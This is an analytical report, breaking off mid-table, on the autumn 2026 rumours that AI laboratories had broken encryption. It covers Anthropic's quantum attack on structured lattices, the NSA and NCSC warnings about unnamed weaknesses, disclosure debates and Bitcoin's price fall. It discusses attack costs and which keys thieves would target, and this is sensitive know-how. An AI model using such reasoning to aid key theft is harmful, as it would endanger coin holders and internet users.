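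The autumn's events suggest that they often wouldn't have, at least for some weeks. Anthropic had already kept quiet about its attack on HAWK and its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to BigGo Finance, OpenAI had its proof that VP ≠ VNP by 6 November and released it only after Anthropic released one on the 23rd. A laboratory that waits more than two weeks to publish a proof that puts nobody's money at risk could easily wait longer to publish a dangerous attack, while it warns the people who would have to repair their systems.

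A laboratory could have solved a public challenge without revealing its method, but even then thieves and intelligence services would have learned that a method existed and was worth looking for. A careful laboratory might want the most exposed owners to move their coins before it demonstrated anything. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weak evidence against a secret method found only days or weeks earlier. It becomes stronger evidence with each month that passes, as more people learn the secret and other laboratories catch up. Curran thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were so close that if one had an important algorithm, the other very likely had it too. If he was right, the secret would have been harder to keep, and rumours would have been one of the first signs that it had leaked.

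A thief who could calculate private keys would have had reason to act quickly. The exposed coins in the oldest outputs alone were worth roughly $100 billion at that week's price, and a thief who waited would risk a rival taking them first or the owners moving them. No known theft has used a private key calculated from a secp256k1 public key. This is fairly good evidence that no criminal had a cheap and general attack, though a patient thief might take small amounts from owners who would blame their own software. It isn't evidence about whether a law-abiding laboratory had such an attack, because the laboratory wouldn't steal the coins.

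On 30 November, Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had still not commented. Anthropic's silence is easy to explain without any attack on Bitcoin, though believers in the rumour could argue that a denial would have been easy if the companies had no breakthrough. Companies often refuse to discuss rumours at all, because once they deny the false ones, their silence gives away the true ones. Anthropic was also about to publish a cryptographic result, so it could not simply say that it had none.

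BigGo Finance reports that Aaronson noticed that OpenAI's October release covered much of mathematics and theoretical computer science but no cryptography. His sources had told him that AI companies were quietly testing whether their models could break important cryptographic systems. OpenAI may have left cryptography out because the results were sensitive, because it chose not to ask the questions, or because the models found nothing. The gap suggests that the laboratories were handling cryptography separately, but it isn't evidence of what they had found.

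### Rejecting the rumour while wanting stronger cryptography

Guillemet's dismissal of the rumour is consistent with his long campaign for new signatures. If replacing Bitcoin's signatures takes five years, the work has to begin at least five years before anyone can break the old ones. Someone sure that the rumour was false could still put the chance of a break within those five years at 10%, and consider that far too high.

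His denial carries a little extra weight because he had spent months telling the industry to "migrate now" and could have used the rumour to frighten people into migrating. The effect is small, since Ledger's commercial interest in public confidence gave him a reason to deny the rumour.

NIST's 2030 timetable, which Guillemet had cited, is more of a problem. A fixed date makes sense for a quantum threat, because engineers can watch the machines grow and adjust their plans. A new algorithm for ordinary computers would come with no such milestones, and someone could use it on existing hardware within days of finding it. If AI makes that kind of discovery more likely, it strengthens the case for moving early and for using the same AI systems to check replacement signatures, for which HAWK had been a candidate, before anyone relies on them.

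For the same reason, Mumtaz could consistently call quantum computing an existential threat while denying that an AI had broken Bitcoin in November. His warning was about a machine that nobody has built, not about something that had already happened.

### Why the replies may have been too confident

The Wall Street Journal found that prominent people in cryptocurrency and security were still worried in early December, after both men had answered. The best argument for their worry holds even if the rumour is false.

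Part of it comes from the papers that Guillemet dismissed. A team of AI agents working without mathematicians had broken a 34-year-old record in factoring, and the same batch of results included a large advance in game theory. The factoring algorithm was useless to an attacker, but the agents had produced new mathematics about the problem RSA depends on, and the next result might be useful. As in his October reply to Drake, Guillemet judged the results correctly but did not address what the speed of progress implied.

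Another part is about how little theory supports the belief that these problems are hard. Recht, who had accused Aaronson of spreading rumours, admitted in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* (2026) to having joked online that he wouldn't be surprised if RSA had been broken. His post is subtitled "Factoring integers has no right being so hard", and he calls factoring one of the most perplexing puzzles in complexity theory.

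One reason for the puzzlement is that yes and no answers about a number's factors can both be checked quickly. If N has a prime factor smaller than some number m, that factor proves it, and if it doesn't, the complete list of N's prime factors proves that. For the hardest problems in NP, nobody knows short proofs of both answers, and most theorists believe that none exist. Linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of simple constraints) and testing whether a number is prime also have quick checks for both answers, and researchers found polynomial-time methods for them in 1979 and 2002. Factoring is one of the best-known problems of this kind without a published polynomial-time method.

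Recovering a Bitcoin private key is a problem of the same kind. If the question is whether the private key behind a given public key is smaller than m, the private key itself proves the answer, yes or no. So theorists have less reason to think key recovery is hard than they have for the hardest problems in NP. The remaining evidence that it is hard is the long record of failed attempts, which had looked less reassuring since October.

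This is a sound argument that a break is possible, and some evidence that one could come sooner than people had assumed. It is weak evidence that a break existed in November, which the two men had denied. Two problems of this kind turned out to be easy, but people remember those cases because they were solved, and cryptographers have studied key recovery on elliptic curves for about forty years with a lot of money at stake.

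More damaging evidence came afterwards. *Crypto's AI Security Threat Could Hit Prices Before It Hits Wallets* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and other US government bodies issued a warning about cryptography on 2 December. According to *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the leading laboratories had told the NSA that they were making much faster progress on breaking encryption than they had expected. That progress means the laboratories had more to hide than Guillemet could have learned from Google's papers, though it is not the complete break he had doubted.

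## 30 November 2026: Anthropic publishes its lattice results

Anthropic sent drafts of its papers to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, as Otto reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). Several cryptographers were already reading the result behind part of the rumour when Guillemet was telling people not to worry about Google's papers. Anthropic published the papers late on Monday 30 November, after the reviewers' preparations had become news.

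### The review group appears before the papers

CIRG, the review group whose website went up on Sunday 29 November, has 21 members from universities, research institutions and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. They serve in a personal capacity. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group advises on how to disclose an attack, inform the people it affects, and plan systems that can cope with one. The group did not explain on its site how it would choose incidents or whether it had any formal authority.

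This fed the rumour because the word "incident" in the group's name suggested that there had been one, and the only statement on the site was marked "Forthcoming". Weis, who announced the group, also worked for one of the two laboratories in the rumours. Coinbase had written the day before that it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat, and that nobody had publicly broken a major blockchain's signature scheme. Everything CIRG later published was consistent with that.

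The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that several members of the group had received Anthropic's papers almost two weeks earlier, so people who suspected that the group knew something were right.

### What Nadim Kobeissi said

Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, gave the first specific public account on Monday. He wrote on X that he had seen an unreleased Anthropic paper, according to Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026). "Yes, there is a result. Yes, it's very significant," he wrote, but he said it did not concern RSA. He added that the discovery seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Kobeissi Says Anthropic Cryptography Result Does Not Concern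 RSA* (2026).

His denial was about RSA, but it also held for Bitcoin's deployed signatures, because the papers deal only with lattices. That evening, Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, also cited a US government source who had told *New Scientist* that the work was theoretical, and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, who said it would not threaten today's encryption.

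Kobeissi's post was more useful than most of what came before it, because he ruled out a particular system and anyone could check his claim within hours. A result can be very significant to cryptographers and still be harmless to everyone else, but explaining how requires some detail about lattices.

### Equations with small errors

Much of lattice cryptography depends on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Someone picks secret numbers and publishes equations about them that are all slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is a = 3 and b = 5, and the arithmetic wraps round at 17. The published equations might be:

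- 2a + 7b ≈ 8
- 5a + b ≈ 2
- 4a + 9b ≈ 6

The exact values are 7, 3 and 6, so the errors are +1, −1 and 0. Without errors, any two of these equations would be enough to find the secret. Treating the first two as exact gives a = 11 and b = 15, which is far from the secret and misses the third equation by 3. There are only 289 possible pairs, so one can try them all, and only (3, 5) comes within 1 of every equation. The smallest version of ML-KEM, one of the US standards, has 512 unknowns, and its arithmetic wraps round at 3,329.

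This is another form of the problem of finding the nearest grid point. The exact answers for all possible secrets form a lattice, and the published answers together give a position close to one of its points.

In plain LWE the coefficients are random, so 512 equations in 512 unknowns need a table of 262,144 numbers. The standards save space by building the table from square blocks. The first column of a block determines the others, because each is a shifted copy of the one before it with one sign changed. Four 256-by-256 blocks fill the same table, so 1,024 numbers are enough to describe it. Cryptographers call this version Module-LWE. The width of a block is the degree, n, and the number of blocks along each side is the rank, k, so here n is 256 and k is 2. Ring-LWE has k = 1.

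Lattices with such a pattern are called "structured", and attackers can try to exploit the pattern. Some cryptographers distrusted this structure long before November. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that no expert would still base a system's security on ideal lattices, the structured lattices behind Ring-LWE. It also pointed out that a well-known 2012 proof supporting Ring-LWE assumes that problems on those lattices are hard.

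### One attack and three papers in support

One of Anthropic's four papers describes an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. The other three strengthen the theoretical case for cryptography on unstructured lattices, which is slower but may have fewer weaknesses to exploit. Unreleased Claude models produced all four papers.

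A polynomial such as n^8 has a fixed exponent, while the exponent of a quasi-polynomial grows with n, but only about as fast as log n or a fixed power of log n. The three formulas below are invented examples, chosen to be equal at n = 256.

| n | Polynomial: n^8 | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) | Exponential: 2^(n/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
| 1,024 | 2^80 | 2^100 | 2^256 |
| 4,096 | 2^96 | 2^144 | 2^1,024 |
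| 65,536 | 2^128 | 2^256 | 2^16,384 |

Theorists had expected these lattice problems to behave roughly as in the last column, even for a quantum computer. Anthropic's algorithm moves them to the third column, which is why Kobeissi could call the result very significant.

However, the attack needs a far larger quantum computer than any available in 2026. It applies only to lattices with the block pattern described above, where n is a power of two, and it has an advantage only when n is extremely large. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standardised schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024.

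Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. A footnote to its assessment mentions separate work in which researchers used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time. That attack weakens structured lattices much less than Anthropic's quantum attack, which also dates from the autumn of 2026.

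The papers come with proofs in Lean. Lean checks that the formal statement is true, but a person still has to compare it with the statement in the paper. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that Anthropic's repository lists where the formal statements differ from those in the papers.

### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA are not broken

Two of the US post-quantum standards use structured lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret encryption key and already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal and iMessage. ML-DSA is a signature scheme, and fewer systems use it so far. Ryan adds that the result could also affect the security analysis of a third scheme, the signature system FN-DSA.

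CIRG used AI models to optimise Anthropic's attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would need against the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. It found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000, a 302-digit number, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. CIRG called the scale "galactic". Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) put the running time at longer than the life of the galaxy, which greatly understates it. The older attacks are already hopeless, but they need far fewer operations, so someone with the necessary quantum computer would do better to use them.

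An attack can be nearly polynomial and still this slow because of a factor in the exponent. CIRG gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as n^(poly(k) × log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. If poly(k) were 1, an attack at n = 256 would take 256^8, or 2^64, steps, which would be alarming. For the attack to take 2^1000 steps, poly(k) has to be about 16, and the real number of steps is far higher.

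The attack's advantage also appears as n rises with k held fixed, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising k and leaving n at 256. If the polynomial were k², doubling k would turn 2^1000 steps into 2^4000. FN-DSA's stronger version instead doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024, which makes the attack's growth rate more relevant to it, though both degrees are still small for this attack.

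### Whether the attack will get better

CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements "in the near future", but leaves open whether they will ever make a real system easier to break. It doesn't give its reasons, but one is probably that the first version of a new method tends to be inefficient, especially when it was designed to prove a theorem about growth. Another is that very few people had worked on this method by 30 November.

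The result is still very far from a practical attack. Anthropic's July attack on HAWK had halved an exponent. Three such halvings would reduce 2^1000 to 2^125, and the true starting point is well above 2^1000, even after CIRG's own optimising. A practical attack would therefore probably need another new idea rather than a series of refinements. But an AI system produced the current one, and it would be rash to assume that the next is decades away.

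Anthropic was a little more reassuring than its reviewers. According to Otto's report of the publication, it had tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. Anthropic did say that the findings lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), but it still ranked both standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available. CIRG's more open answer about the attack's future seems safer, because a failure to make a two-week-old method practical is weak evidence of what others may do with it.

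### What the reviewers and NIST advised

CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Delay would leave people on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. It advised new adopters to choose the highest security level their application can support, which helps against this attack because a larger k increases the resources it needs. It also encouraged hybrids, which make an attacker defeat two schemes built on different mathematics, and systems that let designers replace a scheme quickly. It wanted NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key cryptography, even less efficient ones. NIST has already chosen one backup that does not use lattices, HQC, but it is for agreeing on encryption keys and cannot produce signatures.

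Ryan's advice to people who already use the standards was "Right now, do nothing." He thought a hurried change of keys or algorithms was more likely than the new attack to expose data.

Finally, CIRG asked the AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. Such a report about secp256k1 would have been more useful to Bitcoin's users in November than any of the denials. If a laboratory had run its best models against the curve for months and made no progress, that would be real evidence of the curve's security.

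On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their move to them, starting with critical systems, and said that it and other cryptographers urgently needed to reconsider how long the older systems would last. Soghoian (2026) adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older systems, which would bring forward the dates Guillemet had been citing since June.

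As Soghoian also points out, NIST named no algorithms, and the confidence it expressed seems to cover only the published lattice work. Its statement therefore supports ML-DSA as a possible successor to Bitcoin's current signatures but offers no assurance about the current ones, which belong to the "quantum-vulnerable" group that NIST wants people to stop using.

### What changed for Bitcoin

The papers Anthropic published on 30 November did not make any bitcoin easier to steal. Bitcoin's signatures use an elliptic curve and a hash function, and the papers are about neither.

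Bitcoin might use lattice-based signatures in the future. In August the cryptocurrency newsletter Cryptopolitan wrote that the proposal known as BIP-360 was linked to two NIST schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA uses structured lattices, while SLH-DSA uses only hash functions, so the new attack does not affect it. HAWK had just failed, and the newsletter said that relying on the two better-tested schemes looked wiser than it had a week earlier. It also asked whether AI would eventually find something useful against them. Four months later AI had found an attack on the family of lattices that ML-DSA uses, but a thief could not use it.

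The result is a poor reason to keep Bitcoin's present signatures. Babbush and colleagues estimate that 90 million Toffoli gates, or roughly 2^26, would be enough to break secp256k1, while the new attack on ML-DSA-44 needs more than 2^1000 operations. The two figures don't count exactly the same thing, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. Bitcoin's developers could also follow the advice on hybrids and require both an elliptic-curve signature and a lattice one. Then, even if ML-DSA failed completely, a thief would still have to break the elliptic-curve signature.

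Bitcoin has an advantage over encrypted messaging because a signature only has to resist forgery while coins depend on it. An eavesdropper can record messages today and read them if ML-KEM fails in twenty years, but owners who moved their coins to a stronger scheme in time would lose nothing. However, a decentralised network changes its signature scheme slowly, so Bitcoin would struggle to follow the advice to swap schemes quickly.

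The papers are also some evidence about whether AI could soon break Bitcoin. Ring-LWE dates from 2010, and structured lattices had years of review before NIST adopted them, yet the new algorithm greatly weakens them in theory, though not in practice. Age therefore looks like a weaker protection than it did in July, after AI had defeated HAWK, a young design, but only slightly weakened AES, an old one. However, elliptic curves have been under attack for about twice as long as structured lattices, and secp256k1 doesn't have the block pattern that the algorithm exploits.

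### The papers set against the rumours

| Claim | Date | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory has broken ECDSA | 15 November | Nothing on elliptic curves |
| Has Anthropic attacked Ring-LWE? | 20 November | Yes, for some versions, with a quantum computer and at sizes nobody uses |
| A laboratory can factor in polynomial time | 21 November | Nothing on factoring |
| P = NP | 24 November | Nothing that implies it |
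| A theoretical breakthrough is coming that endangers no system in use | 27 November | A close match |
| A laboratory has cracked RSA-2048 | 29 November | Nothing on RSA |

The two entries that fit the published results are the question about Ring-LWE and Aaronson's description of what he had specifically been told. Both were narrower and less frightening than the claims that spread most widely.

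The dates give some indication of where the others came from. Anthropic sent out its drafts on 16 November. The question about Ring-LWE followed four days later, and the factoring story a day after that, so either could have started with a leak from a reviewer. The anonymous post about ECDSA is harder to explain this way because it appeared on 15 November, the day before the drafts went out. Its author either heard something from inside a laboratory, heard about a different result, or made it up.

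The lattice papers can't be used to decide between these. Other discoveries were also secret, and Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that the official warning of 2 December was about those.

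## 2 to 6 December 2026: governments warn of findings that remain unpublished

Three US government bodies issued that warning on Wednesday 2 December: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the government. They confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The agencies did not name an algorithm, and neither did Anthropic or OpenAI when they acknowledged the findings three days later.

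### Two US texts on one day

Much of the joint statement, which the NSA published on its website, praises American technology companies and describes their work with the government. The agencies also wrote that American "SI" companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". (SI stands for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) In consultation with the companies, the agencies assessed that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

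The NSA also issued a press release that sounded more alarming. It told the operators and suppliers of national security systems, such as classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and referred to a "significant threat". A summary line above Kobie's *Confused by warnings?* (2026) describes the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the government. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

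The two statements, both signed by the NSA, are easier to reconcile than this suggests. The agency's press release, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, applies the words "significant threat" to the new findings "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", not to the findings alone. The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. That leaves room for an attack that only a few rich governments could run today, or for a weakness that might become a widespread threat once someone turned it into a usable attack.

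Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. But some of the urgency has a routine explanation. A deadline in the NSA's own rules for national security systems fell on 1 January, as Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

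In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) adds that officials know how slowly the government changes its systems. His example is DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address records. Federal agencies had until December 2009 to adopt it, and almost seventeen years later NIST can still find federal domains without signatures. An agency with that record might reasonably tell everyone to hurry even if the attack it had heard about was years from being practical.

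### What people read into the NSA's list

A technical advisory came with the press release. In it the NSA told operators to record which algorithms each system uses and to look particularly for any that it had not approved. Its examples included pairing-based cryptography, a signature scheme called EdDSA, and every elliptic curve other than P-384 and P-521 when used for signatures or for agreeing on keys. (P-384 and P-521 are US government curves, named after the number of bits in their primes.)

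Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, falls under that wording, as does almost every other curve. Matishak and Martin point out that the listed methods include some used in cryptocurrencies, but that the NSA did not call any of them broken or weakened. The NSA had not approved any of them for national security systems anyway.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, thought the list revealed more. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), a post he called hastily drafted, he speculated that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He named P-256 and Curve25519, which protect much of the internet's traffic, but did not mention secp256k1.

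Valsorda based his argument on what the NSA flagged and what it tolerated. It flagged P-256 and EdDSA but not RSA. It also flagged pairing-based schemes, most of which work in groups of about 256 bits. It accepted P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA, and sometimes even 2,048-bit RSA, as a stopgap for the root keys on which certificate chains depend. It also allowed a hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM, although it had previously advised against hybrids. Valsorda took this change as a sign of haste. He thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, because AI companies had found it and nobody had reported the leap in quantum hardware that a quantum attack would need.

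Hurst, who trusts Valsorda's judgment, drew a weaker conclusion from the same list. NSA guidance from May 2025 had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected those choices with or without a new attack. Matthew Garrett, a security developer, writes in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) that the NSA typically recommends one algorithm from each family, so leaving one out doesn't mean the agency considers it insecure.

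These objections remove most of the support for Valsorda's reading. The change of mind about hybrids is harder to explain by old guidance, but an agency in a hurry for any reason might allow the option that most software already supports. Hurst concedes that Valsorda may be right. The NSA had not confirmed that reading by the next day, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and called it "a big deal". Asked in effect what to worry about, he told people to assume "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". His answer is compatible with Valsorda's view that RSA might hold up for a while. RSA and elliptic curves make up nearly all the public-key cryptography that the new standards are meant to replace, so someone who wanted everyone to migrate, and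 who had promised not to give details, would say the same thing whichever algorithm was affected.

So Prince's post doesn't support Musk's earlier remark that a laboratory had cracked RSA-2048. Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, found no public evidence for that claim. Stone also quoted Ross McKerchar, security chief at Sophos, who wrote that claims about a particular algorithm "go beyond the public evidence". The claim that someone has broken 256-bit curves also goes beyond the public evidence.

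### The British clarification

On Thursday 3 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) clarified that the agencies were not referring to Anthropic's lattice papers, published on 30 November. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, that it affected different algorithms, which people already rely on, and that Anthropic's lattice work was "not in the same ballpark", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

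This was more than the Americans had said, because the NCSC, which has its own cryptographers, was vouching for the result. It had learned of the result from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how anyone had checked it. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, so Valsorda's inference that it ran on ordinary computers also remained unconfirmed.

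Whitehouse stressed there was "no immediate threat". He did not expect that criminals could use the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security", and said the public "should not worry about their bank account security". The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said the discovery showed the timetable's dates were not optional.

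His reassurance doesn't fully apply to Bitcoin. He based part of it on post-quantum encryption, which already protects about 70% of British internet traffic and which automatic updates will extend to people who do nothing. Bitcoin's signatures have no such protection, and no company can push out an update to replace them.

Bitcoin can also offer attackers a larger reward for breaking a single key. If breaking one key cost $10 million, nobody would pay that to read one person's banking session. But a Bitcoin key controlling 1,000 BTC was worth about $44 million at the price on 5 December, and a thief can see on the blockchain which keys control the most. Nothing public indicates that the discovery applies to Bitcoin's curve. If it did, an attack too expensive to use against most people could still be worth running against the largest holders.

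### What the companies said

Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice. In a two-sentence statement, published in full in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they supported a faster move to NIST's new standards and said they were helping others to make it. They did not mention the discoveries, although two of the companies had made them.

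On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and posed no immediate threat to the public.

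They also wrote that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". Programmers can fix faulty software, like that behind the Coldcard thefts, without changing the algorithm. A weakness in the mathematics affects even correct implementations of the algorithm, so users need longer keys or a different algorithm.

But "weakness" covers a very wide range. Hurst had complained that the agencies did not say how much security the affected algorithms had lost or what an attack would cost, and the companies didn't say either. For any scheme that was designed to need 2^128 steps, at the generous speed of 10^18 steps a second, the possibilities include these:

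| Steps the new attack needs | Time to break one key |
|---|---|
| 2^110 | about 40 million years |
| 2^80 | about two weeks |
| 2^64 | about 18 seconds |

Cryptographers would call all three a mathematical weakness. The official assurances would be consistent with either of the first two rows but are hard to reconcile with the last.

The two companies that know most about the findings are bringing forward the migration of their own systems "from several years out to the first half of 2027", and will move critical systems sooner, which suggests they take the matter seriously. Matishak and Martin report that a US executive order signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 to move key agreement on their most important systems, and until 2031 to move signatures. The companies' deadline is about three years before the first of these.

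Changing that many systems in a few months is expensive, so the decision is better evidence of how seriously the companies take the threat than the wording of a press release. It doesn't show that a practical attack exists. The companies may expect their next models to find something worse, and they have particular reason to be careful because spies and thieves would like to steal those models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent. That is a fair reading, but a company that plans to replace its cryptography by June is not treating the danger as remote.

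The companies named NIST's post-quantum standards as unaffected by the findings but, as The Rupture Brief notes, did not say whether elliptic curves are affected, which is the most important question for Bitcoin. Their silence doesn't suggest that elliptic curves are affected, because they did not say that RSA or any other older public-key system was unaffected either. They would probably have kept silent about all of these systems to protect any that were affected.

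### Whether to name the affected algorithms

Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who had advised in October against rushing to move funds, objected to this secrecy. He wanted the researchers to publish their findings or at least name the affected algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI refused to publish their methods or even the exact dates of their discoveries.

One practical argument for naming the algorithms is that engineers who can't yet install post-quantum signatures have to choose a stopgap. An engineer who believes Valsorda will move from P-256 to RSA, while one who believes Musk may do the reverse. Neither claim can be checked, and a hurried change in the wrong direction would be worse than none. Stone adds that rumours grew because the warning gave no names, and that scammers can use such news to sell "quantum-proof" wallets. He advises ignoring any message that tells people to send their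 coins to a new address or type a recovery phrase into a website.

Two laboratories, at least two governments and at least one other company have information that could be worth a great deal to anyone trading bitcoin. The Rupture Brief raises the concern that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is increasingly confined to two companies and the officials they consult. No evidence has emerged that anyone has traded on the information, but outsiders cannot check.

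However, even naming the flawed algorithm would help an attacker. People give up on problems that look hopeless, as Anthropic's model at first did with AES. Once they know that a particular algorithm has a flaw, they have a reason to keep going.

Secrecy helps only until others find the same weaknesses. The companies justify their research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they note that American laboratories are not the only ones. They also found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third group with a comparable model could do so too. These are good reasons to look for weaknesses, but they are also reasons to think that secrecy won't last long.

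Justin Drake had guessed that openly available models trailed the laboratories' unreleased ones by about nine months. If he is right, anyone might have access to models that could repeat the work by about September 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have replaced their own cryptography before then, but Bitcoin's users have no plan that would protect them in time. Keeping the findings unpublished for a few months is therefore a great help to a company that controls its own servers, but less help to a network that can't agree on a change in that time.

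Software researchers face a smaller version of this problem, and many give the maker of a faulty program a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI set no date. They could hardly promise that the whole internet would be ready in 90 days, but they could have said, without helping an attacker, when they would at least name the algorithms or next review the question. They could also prove how strong their attack is without revealing it, as Babbush and colleagues did for their quantum circuits, although a useful proof would probably have to identify the algorithm.

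The case for Buterin's milder demand, that the algorithm be named, is stronger than the case for publishing the method. Publishing a method before people have replaced the system it breaks would mainly help thieves and spies. Naming the algorithm would help them less and defenders more, and the case for naming it grows as the best-informed organisations finish their repairs. Whether naming it was already justified in early December depends on how practical the attack is, which only the people keeping it secret could judge.

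### What this does to the November replies

Guillemet's claim that the six Google papers "didn't break anything" still stands, since nothing in the official statements concerns those papers. His doubt about "a complete cryptographic break" also stands, because everyone with direct knowledge who has described the findings, from Whitehouse to the two laboratories, has denied that the public is in immediate danger. Experts interviewed for Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption as a whole.

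His explanation that the rumour very likely came from Google's papers now looks less convincing. By 5 December it was clear that two laboratories had found real weaknesses in deployed cryptography "in recent months", so they probably knew of at least some of them when he was writing. The people who said in November that laboratories were hiding something of this kind were right about that, but this doesn't show that they were right about ECDSA, factoring or RSA-2048, or that their stories came from these findings.

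Mumtaz had denied that a laboratory could break Bitcoin's cryptography. Nobody has produced evidence against him, but his denial now needs more support. Until 2 December, a reader could defend it by saying that no laboratory was known to have weakened any widely used public-key system. Anyone who now says that secp256k1 is safe has to argue that it isn't among the unnamed algorithms, and neither man has published a reason to think it isn't.

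The argument that nobody had demonstrated a break has weakened the most. Two companies held findings serious enough to prompt the NSA to speak out, yet the public saw no solved challenge, forged signature or stolen coins. A real discovery could therefore exist without a public demonstration, at least for a few months. The lack of one is still good evidence that criminals were not using a cheap attack on Bitcoin keys.

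The claims that people kept mixing up now have different levels of support. The claim that AI has weakened some cryptography in use no longer rests on rumour. The claim that AI could soon break Bitcoin is more plausible than it was in November, because the laboratories' models have now found mathematical flaws in systems that experts trusted enough to deploy. The claim that AI has already broken Bitcoin has almost no new evidence that anyone can check. To settle it, an outsider would need to know whether the findings apply to secp256k1, how many steps the attack takes and whether it needs a quantum computer. The people who know had answered none of these questions by 6 December.

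## October to December 2026: Bitcoin's price and the plans to replace its signatures

Many bitcoin owners sold before they had those answers. On Saturday 5 December the price fell to $40,906.74, its lowest since January 2024, according to the Coin Metrics data in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). That was about half the price on 4 November and less than a third of the October 2025 record, which was above $126,000 according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026).

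The table below starts with the average price the company Keel Infrastructure received for the 2,520 BTC it sold in the third quarter. EconoTimes put the total at about $192 million. The price late on 2 December comes from Torpey's *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (2026), and the next day's low comes from Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026).

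| Date in 2026 | Price of one bitcoin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July to September | about $76,000 | EconoTimes |
| 4 November | about $82,000 | Inquisitr |
| 30 November | about $59,600 | 채 |
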